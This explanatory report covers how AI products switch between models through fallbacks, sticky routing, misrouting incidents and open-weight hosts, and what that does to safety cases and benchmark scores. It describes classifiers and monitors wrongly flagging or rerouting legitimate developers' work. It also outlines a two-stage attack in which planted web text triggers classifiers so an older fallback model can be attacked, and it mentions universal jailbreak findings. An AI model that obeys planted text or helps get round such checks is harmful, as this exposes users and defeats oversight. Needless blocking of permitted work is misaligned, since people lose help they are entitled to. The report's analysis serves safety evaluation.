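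The second model also has less context than the first one did. Claude models store their reasoning in separate blocks. Only Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 can read Fable 5.1's blocks, so the API removes them when Opus takes over. In a streamed handoff, Opus receives the visible text of the partial answer but not the reasoning or tool calls behind it. It may have to continue a plan without a record of why Fable chose it or which alternatives Fable rejected as unsafe.

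After a fallback, sticky routing keeps the conversation on the second model. The API stores a fingerprint of the conversation so far and the name of the model that answered. For about an hour, it sends later requests that have fallback enabled straight to that model. This avoids paying for another attempt that a classifier would probably decline. But Anthropic describes the routing as "best-effort" and warns developers that Fable may be tried again at any time. A safety case therefore can't assume that a conversation will stay with Opus 4.8 or return to Fable after exactly an hour. In June the feature worked only when the application waited for complete answers. By the autumn it also covered streaming, which changed the route that requests were likely to take in existing products.

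Text that the user didn't write can trigger the switch, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, files, search results and material from connected services. Someone could therefore plant text that triggers the classifiers on a web page, moving a user's conversation to an older model, and then attack that model. paddo notes that in some of Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, the successful attacks were concentrated in answers from fallback models. It is unclear how practical such a two-stage attack would be, but a safety case should assume that a third party can cause the switch.

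By default, Anthropic's apps, including the coding tool Claude Code, switch to the Opus model when a request is flagged and stay on it until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a flagged request pauses the conversation. The API has no fallback by default. A developer can enable it for the main conversation, but the setting does not cover model calls made inside a tool, so an agent may keep working with Opus while one of its helpers receives a refusal.

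The apps also use Anthropic's own system prompt. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports that the safety instructions in that prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. API developers write their own system prompts, so they can't rely on the results from the apps even when the same model answers.

### One conversation, turn by turn

Suppose a company's support assistant uses Fable 5.1 through the API, with streamed answers and Opus 4.8 as the only fallback. An engineer asks the assistant for help with a web server.

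| Turn | What happens | Who writes the answer | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer asks how to read the server's logs. | Fable 5.1 | One attempt, by Fable |
| 2 | The engineer uploads a log that contains an attacker's code. A classifier intervenes halfway through the answer. | Fable 5.1, then Opus 4.8 | Two attempts and a handoff marker |
| 3 | Ten minutes later, the engineer asks for a shorter summary. | Opus 4.8, through sticky routing | One fallback attempt and no handoff marker |
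| 4 | Two hours later, the engineer asks how to prevent another attack. | Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 or both | Depends on the classifier |

The engineer has asked nothing dangerous, and the third question would not have triggered a classifier by itself. Opus 4.8 still answers it because the uploaded log moved the conversation to that model. No model declined that turn, so the response contains no handoff marker, and an operator who measures fallback by counting markers would miss this turn.

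By the fourth turn the sticky record has probably expired, and the API tries Fable again. The attacker's code is still in the conversation. The classifier may decline the request at once, in which case Opus writes the whole answer, or it may intervene partway through. If it lets Fable finish, Fable will be continuing a conversation that Opus partly wrote. The record for that turn would look just like the record for the first, and the two could be told apart only by the conversation history.

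The other outcomes are easier to assess. If Opus 4.8 is overloaded at the second turn, the engineer gets part of an answer and then a refusal. If Fable is overloaded at the first turn, the application gets an error. Opus 4.8 also has its own safety systems and may refuse the log.

Even if every turn gets an answer, that answer can come from Fable alone, Opus alone, or Fable followed by Opus. Because sticky routing can fail at any turn, the four turns can produce 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 sequences. If the first switch were permanent, there would be only nine. Fable could write all four answers, or the switch could occur before or during any of the four answers (1 + 4 × 2 = 9).

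The company can get close to nine by keeping its own record of the switch and sending every later request directly to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's software kit for developers can do this. The company could also wait for complete answers instead of streaming them, which removes the answers written by two models and leaves five sequences. Or it could leave fallback off, so that Fable 5.1 writes every answer and the engineer's log leads to a refusal. That would be the simplest option to defend in a safety case, but the engineer, who was trying to stop an attack, would get no help from the assistant.

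## When a fallback model answers part of the test

The kind of switch that moved the engineer's conversation to Opus 4.8 can also happen during a safety test. An evaluator requests Fable, a classifier declines some of the tasks, and Opus answers those instead. The resulting score reflects both models, but it may well appear in the safety case as Fable's.

If nobody records the switch, answers that Opus wrote count toward Fable's score. If there is no fallback and the evaluator scores each refusal as zero, Fable seems unable to do tasks that it was stopped from finishing. Scoring refusals as zero is the worse mistake in a test for dangerous abilities, because the classifiers block exactly the tasks that matter and the low score looks reassuring.

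### One test, three scores

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The classifiers decline 30 of them, and the model solves 56 of the other 70. An evaluator could report any of three scores.

- **56 per cent**, if refusals count as failures. This is what a customer without a fallback would get. It doesn't show that the model is unable to do the other 44 tasks, because it failed only 14 of them and the classifiers declined the rest.
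- **80 per cent**, if the evaluator counts only the 70 answered tasks. This measures the model's ability on tasks that the classifiers let through. It says little about the declined tasks, which the classifiers picked out by subject. With the classifiers off, the model might have solved anything from 56 to 86 of the 100.
- **71 per cent**, if a fallback model solves 15 of the 30 declined tasks. This describes the product for customers who use that fallback. It could change whenever the developer adjusts the classifiers or picks another fallback, even if the first model stays the same.

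If the tasks measure help with cyberattacks, the developer needs a fourth score, taken with the classifiers off, to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability. An argument that the public can't get dangerous help from the product needs the 71 per cent score, since an attacker doesn't care which model answers. The 56 per cent score would understate the help available by 15 percentage points.

Real scores can differ by much more. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, gives two results that the testing company Vals AI published for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18 per cent (second place) when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable declined, and 55.56 per cent (94th place) when refusals counted as failures.

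If these two numbers come from the same run, they also set limits on Fable's own results. The fallback could add points only on questions the classifiers declined, so they declined at least 37.6 per cent of the test. Fable therefore answered at most 62.4 per cent of the questions and got at least 89 per cent of those right. It ranked 94th because of the classifiers, not because it was weak at science. On Vals AI's overall index, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14 to 74.92 per cent.

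Results on long tasks are harder to divide by model because the switch can come partway through a task. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work by AI agents, Fable passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it completed alone, compared with 23.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 15.8 per cent for Opus 4.8. When Opus took over from Fable, the pass rate was 17.6 per cent. This rate doesn't measure Opus's performance alone, because Fable's earlier work may have helped or hindered it. Comparing models only on the tasks that Fable completed is fairer, but it leaves out the flagged subjects, which a safety case most needs to cover.

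### What Inspect records

According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, the institute's Inspect testing software passes an evaluator's list of fallback models to Anthropic's API, which handles the retries. For each fallback answer, Inspect records the requested model, the model that answered, and the number of requests. It also counts turns that sticky routing sent straight to the fallback, such as the engineer's third, which had no handoff marker.

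Inspect then adds up the fallbacks for each sample (one attempt at one test task). An evaluator needs these counts to separate the 70 tasks in the example from the 30 and report all three scores instead of only the 71 per cent.

The counts cover every model that took part in the sample, including helper agents and any model that graded the answer. If Fable is both the model under test and the grader, a fallback in the count may have affected only the grading. The count also does not show how much the fallback contributed. One answer from Opus in a 200-step task might be trivial or might be the step that solved the problem.

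When no fallback is available, or every fallback also declines, Inspect by default scores the refusal like any other answer. The refusal typically gets a zero, which UK AISI calls "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". An evaluator can instead turn on `fail_on_refusal`, which makes each refusal an error. By default, the first such error stops the whole run, but the evaluator can also tell Inspect to log each error and continue, which in the example would give 70 scores and 30 errors.

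This protection has gaps. Some agents retry after a refusal, and one of Inspect's built-in agents does so three times by default, so it takes four refusals in a row to produce an error. Agent software that runs in the same process as Inspect may catch the error and continue. But if the agent runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment), Inspect fails the sample however the agent reacts.

UK AISI's account of refusal categories mostly agrees with Anthropic's current documentation. It identifies the three categories in which Anthropic charges for early refusals: biology, frontier model development and extraction of reasoning. It omits Anthropic's general category for other harms, though its list includes only examples.

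UK AISI writes that after a successful fallback, the API doesn't report why the first model declined, but Anthropic's documentation says the handoff marker includes the category of the refusal. UK AISI's page may be older, since its list of permitted fallbacks is also out of date. Until the discrepancy is resolved, an evaluator who needs to know whether the 30 declined tasks were about biology or cybersecurity should inspect the raw responses or rerun those tasks without a fallback.

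### The tested route and the customer's route

Inspect's fallback option works only with Anthropic's API. On Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms, and in batch mode, Inspect ignores the option and gives a warning. The same test could therefore score 71 per cent through Anthropic and 56 per cent through a cloud platform. Someone who missed the warning might attribute the difference to the model, or to the host, since hosts can run the same model differently.

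The opposite situation is more serious for a safety case. Suppose an evaluator tests Fable with its fallback through Anthropic's API, but a bank uses Fable through Amazon, with its own code that retries refused requests on another company's model. The 71 per cent figure doesn't cover that other model. The bank's safety case needs a test that follows the same route as its customers' requests, including the retry code.

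### Which model the system cards describe

For each test, Anthropic decides whether to evaluate Mythos, which it treats as the model without safeguards, or Fable, which has the safeguards the public gets. Even a Mythos score may not describe a product exactly, because the version of Mythos 5.1 that approved customers use keeps some classifiers.

The table gives examples from the June *System Card* for Fable 5 and the September *System Card* for Fable 5.1. All scores are percentages.

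| Card | Test | Bare model | Classifiers on, interventions score zero | Classifiers and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 95.5 | – | 95.0 |
| June | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0 | – | 84.3 |
| June | ProgramBench (rebuilding programs) | 84–93 | – | Not reported |
| June | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), with tools | 64.5 | – | – |
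| September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 60.9 | – | 55.8 |
| September | BioMysteryBench (biology data), human-solvable part | 90.3 | – | – |
| September | OSWorld 2.0 (computer use), partial credit | – | 77.9 | – |
| September | Toolathlon (office and web tools) | – | – | 77.8 |
| September | OfficeQA (US Treasury documents) | – | – | 80.2 |
| September | Legal Agent Benchmark, all criteria met | – | – | 19.1 |
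| September | HealthBench (health conversations) | – | – | 66.7 |

In the June Terminal-Bench run, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9 per cent of Fable's attempts, and Fable scored 3.7 points lower than the bare model. If Fable matched the bare model on its other attempts, the score on the attempts Opus took over was about 18 points lower than the bare model's. But on the full test, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7 per cent, only 5.3 points lower than the bare model. Opus may be especially weak on the flagged tasks, taking over partway may lower the score, or chance may have widened the gap.

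The Toolathlon results show how a few interventions can make a comparison between models uncertain. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 252 of 324 attempts (77.8 per cent). A fallback model completed all or part of 11 attempts, and classifiers ended another four, which Anthropic counted as failures. On the 309 attempts that Fable completed alone, its success rate was between 78.0 and 81.6 per cent, depending on how many of the 11 fallback attempts succeeded. Opus 5 scored 80.6 per cent with its classifiers off, so its apparent lead of 2.8 points over Fable might be due entirely to the difference in set-up.

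These labels can easily get lost in a summary. The September summary table puts Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in one column, usually with a single score. In a note under the OSWorld chart, Anthropic says that interventions counted as zero on that test and that Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 finished the task in other cases. For SWE-bench and the multilingual tests, Anthropic names Fable 5.1 but gives no fallback rate.

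The two cards conflict on one point, whether Mythos 5 took the OfficeQA test with the production classifiers on. Anthropic wrote in June that they were on. In September it reported the same scores, 79 per cent, and 67.1 per cent on a harder subset, but said the test had run without those safeguards. Questions about old Treasury documents probably trigger few classifiers, so the scores may be much the same either way. The difference could be large on a biology test. In June, Anthropic found that Fable 5 did worse than the model without safeguards at reading figures from biology papers because its classifiers flagged the images.

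Most of the safety evidence also concerns the model without classifiers or fallback. Anthropic's main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, in which other AI models probe for harmful conduct, included about 4,100 investigations. Anthropic then repeated part of the audit on Fable 5.1 with classifiers and fallback, which produced the slightly worse alignment scores that paddo noted. This second audit included only about 720 investigations, all of them conversations in which the investigating model made up any tool results. It therefore provides little evidence about an agent that changes models while working on a real computer.

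Anthropic points out that the less aligned fallback model is also less capable of helping with serious harm. This defence again depends on the safety case for that model. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of fallback, because it used a version of Mythos without cybersecurity classifiers.

Fable 5.2 needs the same labels, since Anthropic kept the fallback.

### How rankings label the result

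Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks AI models, tested Fable 5 before its launch with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Fallbacks occurred in about 8 per cent of tasks, and the blended score of 64.9 put Fable first on the company's Intelligence Index. The company's page *Claude Fable 5* labels the entry "Claude Fable 5 (Max, Opus 4.8 Fallback)" ("Max" is the reasoning setting), so readers can see that two models may have contributed.

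A blended score can understate the difference between the two models. On Humanity's Last Exam, Fable with fallback scored 53 per cent, more than seven points above Opus 4.8 alone, but Opus answered 9 per cent of the questions in the Fable run. If Opus did equally well on those questions in both runs, Fable's entire lead came from the 91 per cent it answered itself.

For Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4 per cent of the output tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. The June figure counted tasks instead, so the two figures don't show that fallback had halved. The measured share of fallback can vary greatly with the unit. In a ProgramBench experiment with teams of agents, Anthropic found that a fallback model completed at least one turn in 72 per cent of attempts, but under 1 per cent of all turns. Anthropic recommended using the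 experiment's scores only to compare ways of organising the agents.

The fallback rate also depends on the test. Artificial Analysis found fallbacks in only 2 per cent of tasks on GDPval-AA, its test of professional work, where Fable 5 had a rating of 1932. Anthropic's June summary table lists the same rating under Fable 5, with a general note that Fable's scores include fallback to Opus 4.8.

Artificial Analysis labels the later model less precisely, as "Claude Fable 5.1 (Max, Default Fallback)". Because Anthropic can change that default, anyone who repeats the test with the same setting may get answers from a different set of models.

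## Two incidents: requests that reached a configuration nobody intended

A company can apply a label such as "Opus 4.8 Fallback" only when it knows which configuration produced the answer. For several weeks in August 2025, Anthropic didn't know that some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were going to the wrong servers. These servers ran the model customers had asked for, but Anthropic had configured them for much longer inputs, and the answers were worse. In February 2026, some users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, got a different model from the one they selected because a safeguard flagged their work as a possible cyberattack.

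### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once. In August 2025 Anthropic was extending Sonnet 4's window to a million tokens. AWS's *Anthropic’s Claude Sonnet 4 in Amazon Bedrock Expanded Context Window* (2025) lists the longer window on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service as a public preview in three US regions, with higher prices for prompts of over 200,000 tokens. Sonnet 4 therefore had two kinds of server, and the router was supposed to send short requests to one and long requests to the other.

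Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives these dates for the fault:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5 August | About 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests start going to the wrong servers |
| 25–26 August | Anthropic introduces two unrelated faults |
| 29 August | A routine load-balancing change sends more short requests to the long-context servers |
| 31 August | In the worst hour, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests go to the wrong servers |
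| 4 September | Anthropic deploys corrected routing logic |
| By 16 September | The correction reaches all of Anthropic's own platform and Google's Vertex AI |
| By 18 September | The correction reaches all of Bedrock |

Load balancing spreads requests across servers so that none gets too many. Nobody intended the load-balancing change on 29 August to affect which kind of server a request reached, but two days later the share of misrouted requests peaked at twenty times its original level.

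The misrouted share of Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18 per cent on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004 per cent, or one request in 250,000, on Vertex AI. An evaluator who tested Sonnet 4 on Vertex AI would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong. But about 30 per cent of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Anthropic's public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), describes the misrouting as resolved on 9 September, although the correction took up to nine more days to reach all of Bedrock. The record lists only Anthropic's own services as affected. A Bedrock customer who relied on it to decide whether a safety case still held would have been misled about the dates and the platforms.

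Anthropic called the misrouted answers "degraded" but didn't report how much worse they were or whether the long-context servers changed how often Sonnet 4 refused harmful requests. In the earlier formula for a product's harm rate, the postmortem therefore gives a good estimate of *p*(*c*), the share of answers from the unintended configuration, but no estimate of *r*(*c*), the rate at which those answers did serious harm.

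### How sticky routing concentrated the harm

Anthropic's routing was sticky in 2025, as it later was for Claude's fallback models. Once a request reached the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same one.

Suppose 1,000 conversations have 20 messages each, and 0.8 per cent of the messages, or 160, go to the wrong servers. If the router chose a server afresh for every message, about 148 conversations would be affected, most of them by only one misrouted message. If every conversation stayed on the server where it started, all 160 messages would be in just eight conversations, and those eight users would get only degraded answers.

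Anthropic said it missed the fault partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes" (quoted in Willison, 2025). A coding agent that makes one bad edit may notice and repair it at the next step. With sticky routing, the next step also runs on the wrong server, so the mistakes are no longer isolated. A test of short, separate tasks would miss this effect even if it reached the servers in the same proportions as real traffic.

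Stickiness does not protect people who start many conversations. If each new session had a 16 per cent chance of starting on the wrong server, as in the worst hour, 29 per cent of users who started two sessions would have at least one on the wrong server. Anthropic did not break down its 30 per cent figure, which could include people who had one misrouted message and people who had hundreds.

### Why the tests missed it

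Anthropic tested changes to its servers with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements and spot checks by engineers, and released them to a small "canary" group first. A canary release helps only if someone can tell that the group is getting worse answers, and Anthropic concluded that its evaluations were too noisy to show this.

A rough calculation shows how hard it would have been to detect the misrouting from a test score. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of a test's questions correctly on the right servers and 70 per cent on the wrong ones. With 0.8 per cent of requests misrouted, the overall score falls by 0.08 percentage points. Chance alone moves the score on a 1,000-question test by about 1.3 points, so the fall is too small to detect. The test would need about a million questions for the fall to be twice the typical chance variation. Even at the 16 per cent peak,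 the score would fall by only 1.6 points.

Checking the route would have been much easier than checking the quality of the answers. If engineers had picked 600 requests at random and compared the length of each with the type of server that handled it, they would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one misrouted request, even at the original rate of 0.8 per cent. They could have done this without judging the answers or reading the conversations, which would have helped because Anthropic's privacy controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

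Diagnosis was slow partly because of the two faults introduced in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler error, sometimes made the software discard the most likely next word. The misrouting and these two faults produced different symptoms at different rates, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change.

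An error that stops requests is far easier to find than one that misroutes them. *Elevated errors across many models* (2025) reports that a network misconfiguration dropped requests to several Claude models in December 2025, and that Anthropic reversed it within 78 minutes. The misrouting lasted 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix, because misrouted requests still produced answers.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations, which it would run continuously on the systems that serve customers, and with better tools for investigating complaints. It specifically expected the continuous evaluations to catch errors like the misrouting. They should help, but the arithmetic above suggests that they would catch a peak of 16 per cent much sooner than a steady 0.8 per cent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a comment on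 the technology forum Hacker News by Mike Hearn, who objected that Anthropic was relying on evaluations where it lacked unit tests, which are small automatic checks that a piece of code does its job. His comment concerned the compiler error, but it applies at least as well to a routing rule.

Users complained about Claude Code again in the spring of 2026, this time for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the complaints to three product changes that each affected a different share of traffic on a different schedule. One of them changed the model's reasoning effort. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic said the API was unaffected. An evaluation that called the API directly would therefore have found nothing wrong, however sensitive it was.

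### Codex users moved to GPT-5.2

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company classified as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could carry out a cyberattack from start to finish, but treated it as High as a precaution.

OpenAI warned in advance, in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), that requests with signs of elevated cyber risk might go to GPT-5.2 instead. On the same day, it acknowledged in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that the monitors might affect legitimate developers during calibration. Developers could regain access by verifying their identity, or report a mistake from within Codex.

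But the product didn't tell users when a switch had happened. On 12 February a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan noticed that Codex had become slower and felt different, turned on detailed logging, and found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the field that names the model. The subscriber's post, *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), asked whether others had seen the same thing. A later comment reports that the rerouting came back even after the user had verified their identity.

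OpenAI then said it planned to add notices linking to the verification process to every version of Codex. A user quoted the statement in the *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* thread on OpenAI's developer forum and complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity". By the end of April, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) described a notice in the product as well as the model field in the logs.

OpenAI does not say in its announcements or documentation how many users were affected. Vaughan found dozens of reports of false alarms on Codex's public issue tracker. One user had been tidying up the interface of their own program, and another was working on an entry for a machine-learning competition. These reports show that mistakes happened and continued for months, but not how common they were. Many users may never have looked at their logs, and those who complained are not a random sample.

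Repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute every request from an account until the user gained trusted access or the restriction expired. During that time, even a request to rename a variable would go to GPT-5.2, so nobody could predict which model would answer from the request alone.

### What the substitution changed

GPT-5.2 could also be misused for hacking. In OpenAI's launch results, it solved 67.7 per cent of a set of hacking challenges, compared with 77.6 per cent for GPT-5.3-Codex. On ordinary work, the gap depended on the task. GPT-5.3-Codex led by 77.3 per cent to 62.2 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, and by 64.7 to 37.9 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the two models were almost level, with GPT-5.3-Codex at 56.8 and GPT-5.2 at 55.6.

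On these figures, a developer the classifier flagged by mistake during command-line or computer-use work could lose more than an attacker it flagged correctly. However, percentage points on different tests aren't strictly comparable, and the hardest attacks may need the ability that GPT-5.2 lacks.

The substitution could also weaken protection against other hazards. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to destroy users' work, for instance by deleting files or reversing their edits. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi reports that the model avoided destructive actions in 88 per cent of cases on OpenAI's test. That result doesn't apply to GPT-5.2, so a safeguard against cyberattacks may have passed a long coding task to a model more likely to delete something important.

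### An error in the API, a substitute in the product

OpenAI's API had a different rule. GPT-5.3-Codex was not yet available through it at launch, but the terms reproduced in the forum thread said that OpenAI could suspend access to the model if suspicious traffic exceeded certain thresholds. The API would then return an error with the code `cyber_policy`.

The rule remains in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which now covers two specialist models, GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI classifies GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the level above High. If a company gives OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend just the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, it may suspend the whole organisation. For customers whose data it does not retain, OpenAI can also reject individual requests, sometimes partway through a streamed answer.

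The error can be more disruptive than a weaker answer, particularly when one person's behaviour cuts off a whole company. But it keeps GPT-5.2 out of the reachable set unless the developer's own software retries the request on that model. A developer also learns of a false alarm at once, whereas the Codex subscriber had to infer it from the speed of the answers.

### Practice in later models

OpenAI stopped making the substitution automatic with GPT-5.6, in mid-2026. When Codex flags a request, it tells the user that an additional safety check is running. If the check finds the answer safe, the answer continues. Otherwise the user sees "This content can't be shown". In some cases Codex also offers to retry the request on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control "will not silently switch models".

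The user now knows about the switch and has to choose it, which removes the main complaint of February, but the reachable set is no smaller. Luna does not use the additional check, so a user who accepts the offer switches models and loses that safeguard. OpenAI notes that its usage policies and other safeguards still apply. The safety case needs evidence that these are enough when Luna receives requests that Codex has just flagged.

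A false alarm can still affect unrelated work. After a run of risky requests, OpenAI may apply the extra check to every request the account sends to GPT-5.6 Sol or Terra, the two more capable versions. OpenAI planned to share this status between Codex and ChatGPT, so activity in one could slow the other. If the check reaches the right answer, a mistaken flag now delays the user instead of moving them to a less capable model.

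OpenAI's promise applies only to this control, and ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety. In the API, the general names for the cyber models may refer to different models depending on the customer's approved access. OpenAI can also change which models these names refer to, much as Anthropic can change its default fallbacks.

Since Anthropic's Fable models also switch with a notice, both companies had largely moved away from silent substitution by the middle of 2026.

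### The designed and the actual reachable set

The *designed reachable set* is the set of configurations that the routing rules permit for each kind of request, and the *actual reachable set* is the set that the running system uses. Anthropic's design excluded short requests from long-context servers, but the system sent them there. OpenAI's design allowed routing to GPT-5.2, but a classifier sent some users to that model when they should have stayed on GPT-5.3-Codex.

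A list of approved servers would not have exposed Anthropic's routing fault, because the long-context servers and the short requests were each legitimate and only their combination was wrong. Checking the model's name would not have helped either, since both kinds of server ran Sonnet 4. In the Codex case, the name was enough to reveal the switch, and a user with access to the logs could find it without OpenAI's help.

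To rule out a fault like Anthropic's, a safety case needs evidence that the system obeys its routing rules, which a review of the rules cannot provide. Each server could record its settings with every answer, and engineers could compare them with the settings the request should have received. The server could also reject any kind of request it isn't meant to handle, which would turn a silent fault into a visible error. To show that the check works, the engineers could deliberately misroute some test traffic and measure how long somebody takes to notice.

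Sampling gives weaker evidence. If engineers check 3,000 randomly chosen requests and find that none went to the wrong server, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the misrouted share is below 0.1 per cent. They would need about 750,000 clean results to support a limit as low as the Vertex AI rate. Both limits apply only while the routing stays the same. A sample from 28 August would have been a poor guide to 31 August, so any change to load balancing should trigger a new check, even if the model hasn't changed.

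Some faults will get past these checks, so the developer should also test a few combinations that the design excludes. Before the incident, Anthropic could have run its safety tests with short requests on the long-context servers. If the results had matched those from the ordinary servers, a month of misrouting would have affected quality but not safety. No developer can test every excluded combination, but they could start with servers that already run the same model.

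When a system switches models by design, as Codex did, the substitute needs safety evidence as thorough as the original's. That evidence should cover every hazard in the safety case, including accidental deletion, and include tasks that change models halfway through. When the company retires the substitute, it needs new evidence for the replacement, as happened when OpenAI soon withdrew both models from Codex for ChatGPT subscribers, according to the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*.

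The developer also needs to measure, on real traffic, how often the classifier misses malicious requests and how often it flags innocent ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious, and the classifier flags 90 per cent of malicious requests and 1 per cent of innocent ones. It will flag about eleven of every 1,000 requests, and about ten of those will be innocent. So even when a classifier looks accurate, most of the developers it sends to the weaker model can be ordinary ones, and account-level restrictions would then send their other requests there too.

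Missed attacks matter more for the cybersecurity claim because they still go to the stronger model. thezvi reports that participants in a competition to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, found six complete and 14 partial ones for GPT-5.3-Codex. UK AISI found another after ten hours. OpenAI judged that the competition's results need not block the release. The safety case would have to justify that judgement with an estimate of how many real attacks the monitors catch, because falling back to GPT-5.2 protects only against requests that are flagged.

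Finally, the developer should watch the share of requests that go to the substitute and set a level at which somebody investigates. A sudden rise could come from a wave of attacks or from a faulty classifier. Reviewing a sample of the flagged requests could show which, if the company's privacy rules allow it.

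## One open-weight model, many hosts

In the Sonnet 4 incident, Anthropic controlled both kinds of server, so it could find and correct the fault. With an open-weight model, no single company controls all the servers. The developer publishes the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and any company with suitable hardware can download them and sell access under the model's name. In late 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed 15 hosts for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. An operator can switch among these hosts to save money or keep working during an outage, and the model name in its logs may stay the same each time.

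Each host of an open-weight model is a separate serving configuration, and some have given much worse answers than others. Moving to another host can therefore still make answers worse, though it seems safer than failing over to a different model.

### What a host can change

Different hosts can get different results from the same weights at the same precision, although in theory the results should match. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025), written for the gateway company OpenRouter, attributes the differences to how complicated it is to run a model for paying customers.

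The best-known difference between hosts is numerical precision. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but rounds the numbers. A low bit count doesn't always mean that the host reduced the precision, though. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of *Kimi K2.6* in a 4-bit format, so a 4-bit host runs that model as intended.

The host's software also prepares the model's input and interprets its output. A *chat template* combines the messages into one long string, with markers showing who wrote each one. A parser then searches the output for *tool calls*, which are structured requests for an application to do something, such as run a search or send an email. If the parser fails on a correctly written call, the application never receives it.

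Hosts also choose the default decoding settings. When users reported strange benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI traced many of them to misused settings, according to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It then locked two of these settings for thinking mode in its own API, so customers can no longer change them.

Limits on output length can lower a model's scores more than rounding does. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that some hosts of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, cut answers off before the model had finished reasoning. On the most restrictive hosts, the model scored half the reference result or less on a set of hard science questions. An evaluator who tested for dangerous scientific ability on one of those hosts would badly underestimate what the same weights can do elsewhere.

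Filters run outside the model, so they don't come with the weights. If a developer's safety results depend on a filter in its own service, they don't apply to a host that hasn't installed one.

### Moonshot's test of its hosts

Moonshot AI built the *K2 Vendor Verifier* after users complained about tool calls on other companies' hosts. The verifier sends the same 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own API.

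The first measure is whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's. Let *H* be the number of requests on which the host's model calls a tool, *M* the number for Moonshot's, and *B* the number on which both do. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2B}{H + M}.$$

It reaches 100 per cent only if the two agree on every request. The second measure is the share of the host's calls that have a valid format, with the required fields in the right places.

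Moonshot published these results for two models on 15 November 2025. The table shows a selection of hosts.

| Host | K2 Thinking: calls | K2 Thinking: valid | K2-0905: calls | K2-0905: valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,958 | 100% | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 100% | 1,453 | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 2,071 | 86.91% | 1,365 | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 1,878 | 95.74% | 1,277 | 72.44% |
| Together | 1,893 | 84.63% | 1,266 | 71.96% |
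| Chutes | 3,657 | 83.05% | 1,271 | 96.70% |
| Google Vertex | 1,945 | 85.76% | – | – |
| Groq | – | – | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | – | – | 644 | 84.47% |

DeepInfra formatted every K2-0905 call correctly but got about one in eight wrong with K2 Thinking. AtlasCloud did much better with K2 Thinking than with K2-0905. A good result for one version of Kimi is therefore weak evidence about the next version, even at the same host.

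Most hosts passed on agreement. Chutes (68.10 per cent) and NovitaAI (72.22 per cent) failed for K2 Thinking, and Groq (69.52 per cent) and Nebius (50.60 per cent) failed for K2-0905. Groq failed even though all its calls were valid, so a correct format doesn't show that the model called tools at the right times.

Rearranging the formula gives a *B* of about 1,912 at Chutes, so the model made nearly all the calls that Moonshot's did and about 1,745 more. At Nebius, *B* is about 485, so the model missed about 790 of Moonshot's 1,274 calls. An assistant that makes extra tool calls may send an email nobody asked for, while one that misses calls may skip a safety check.

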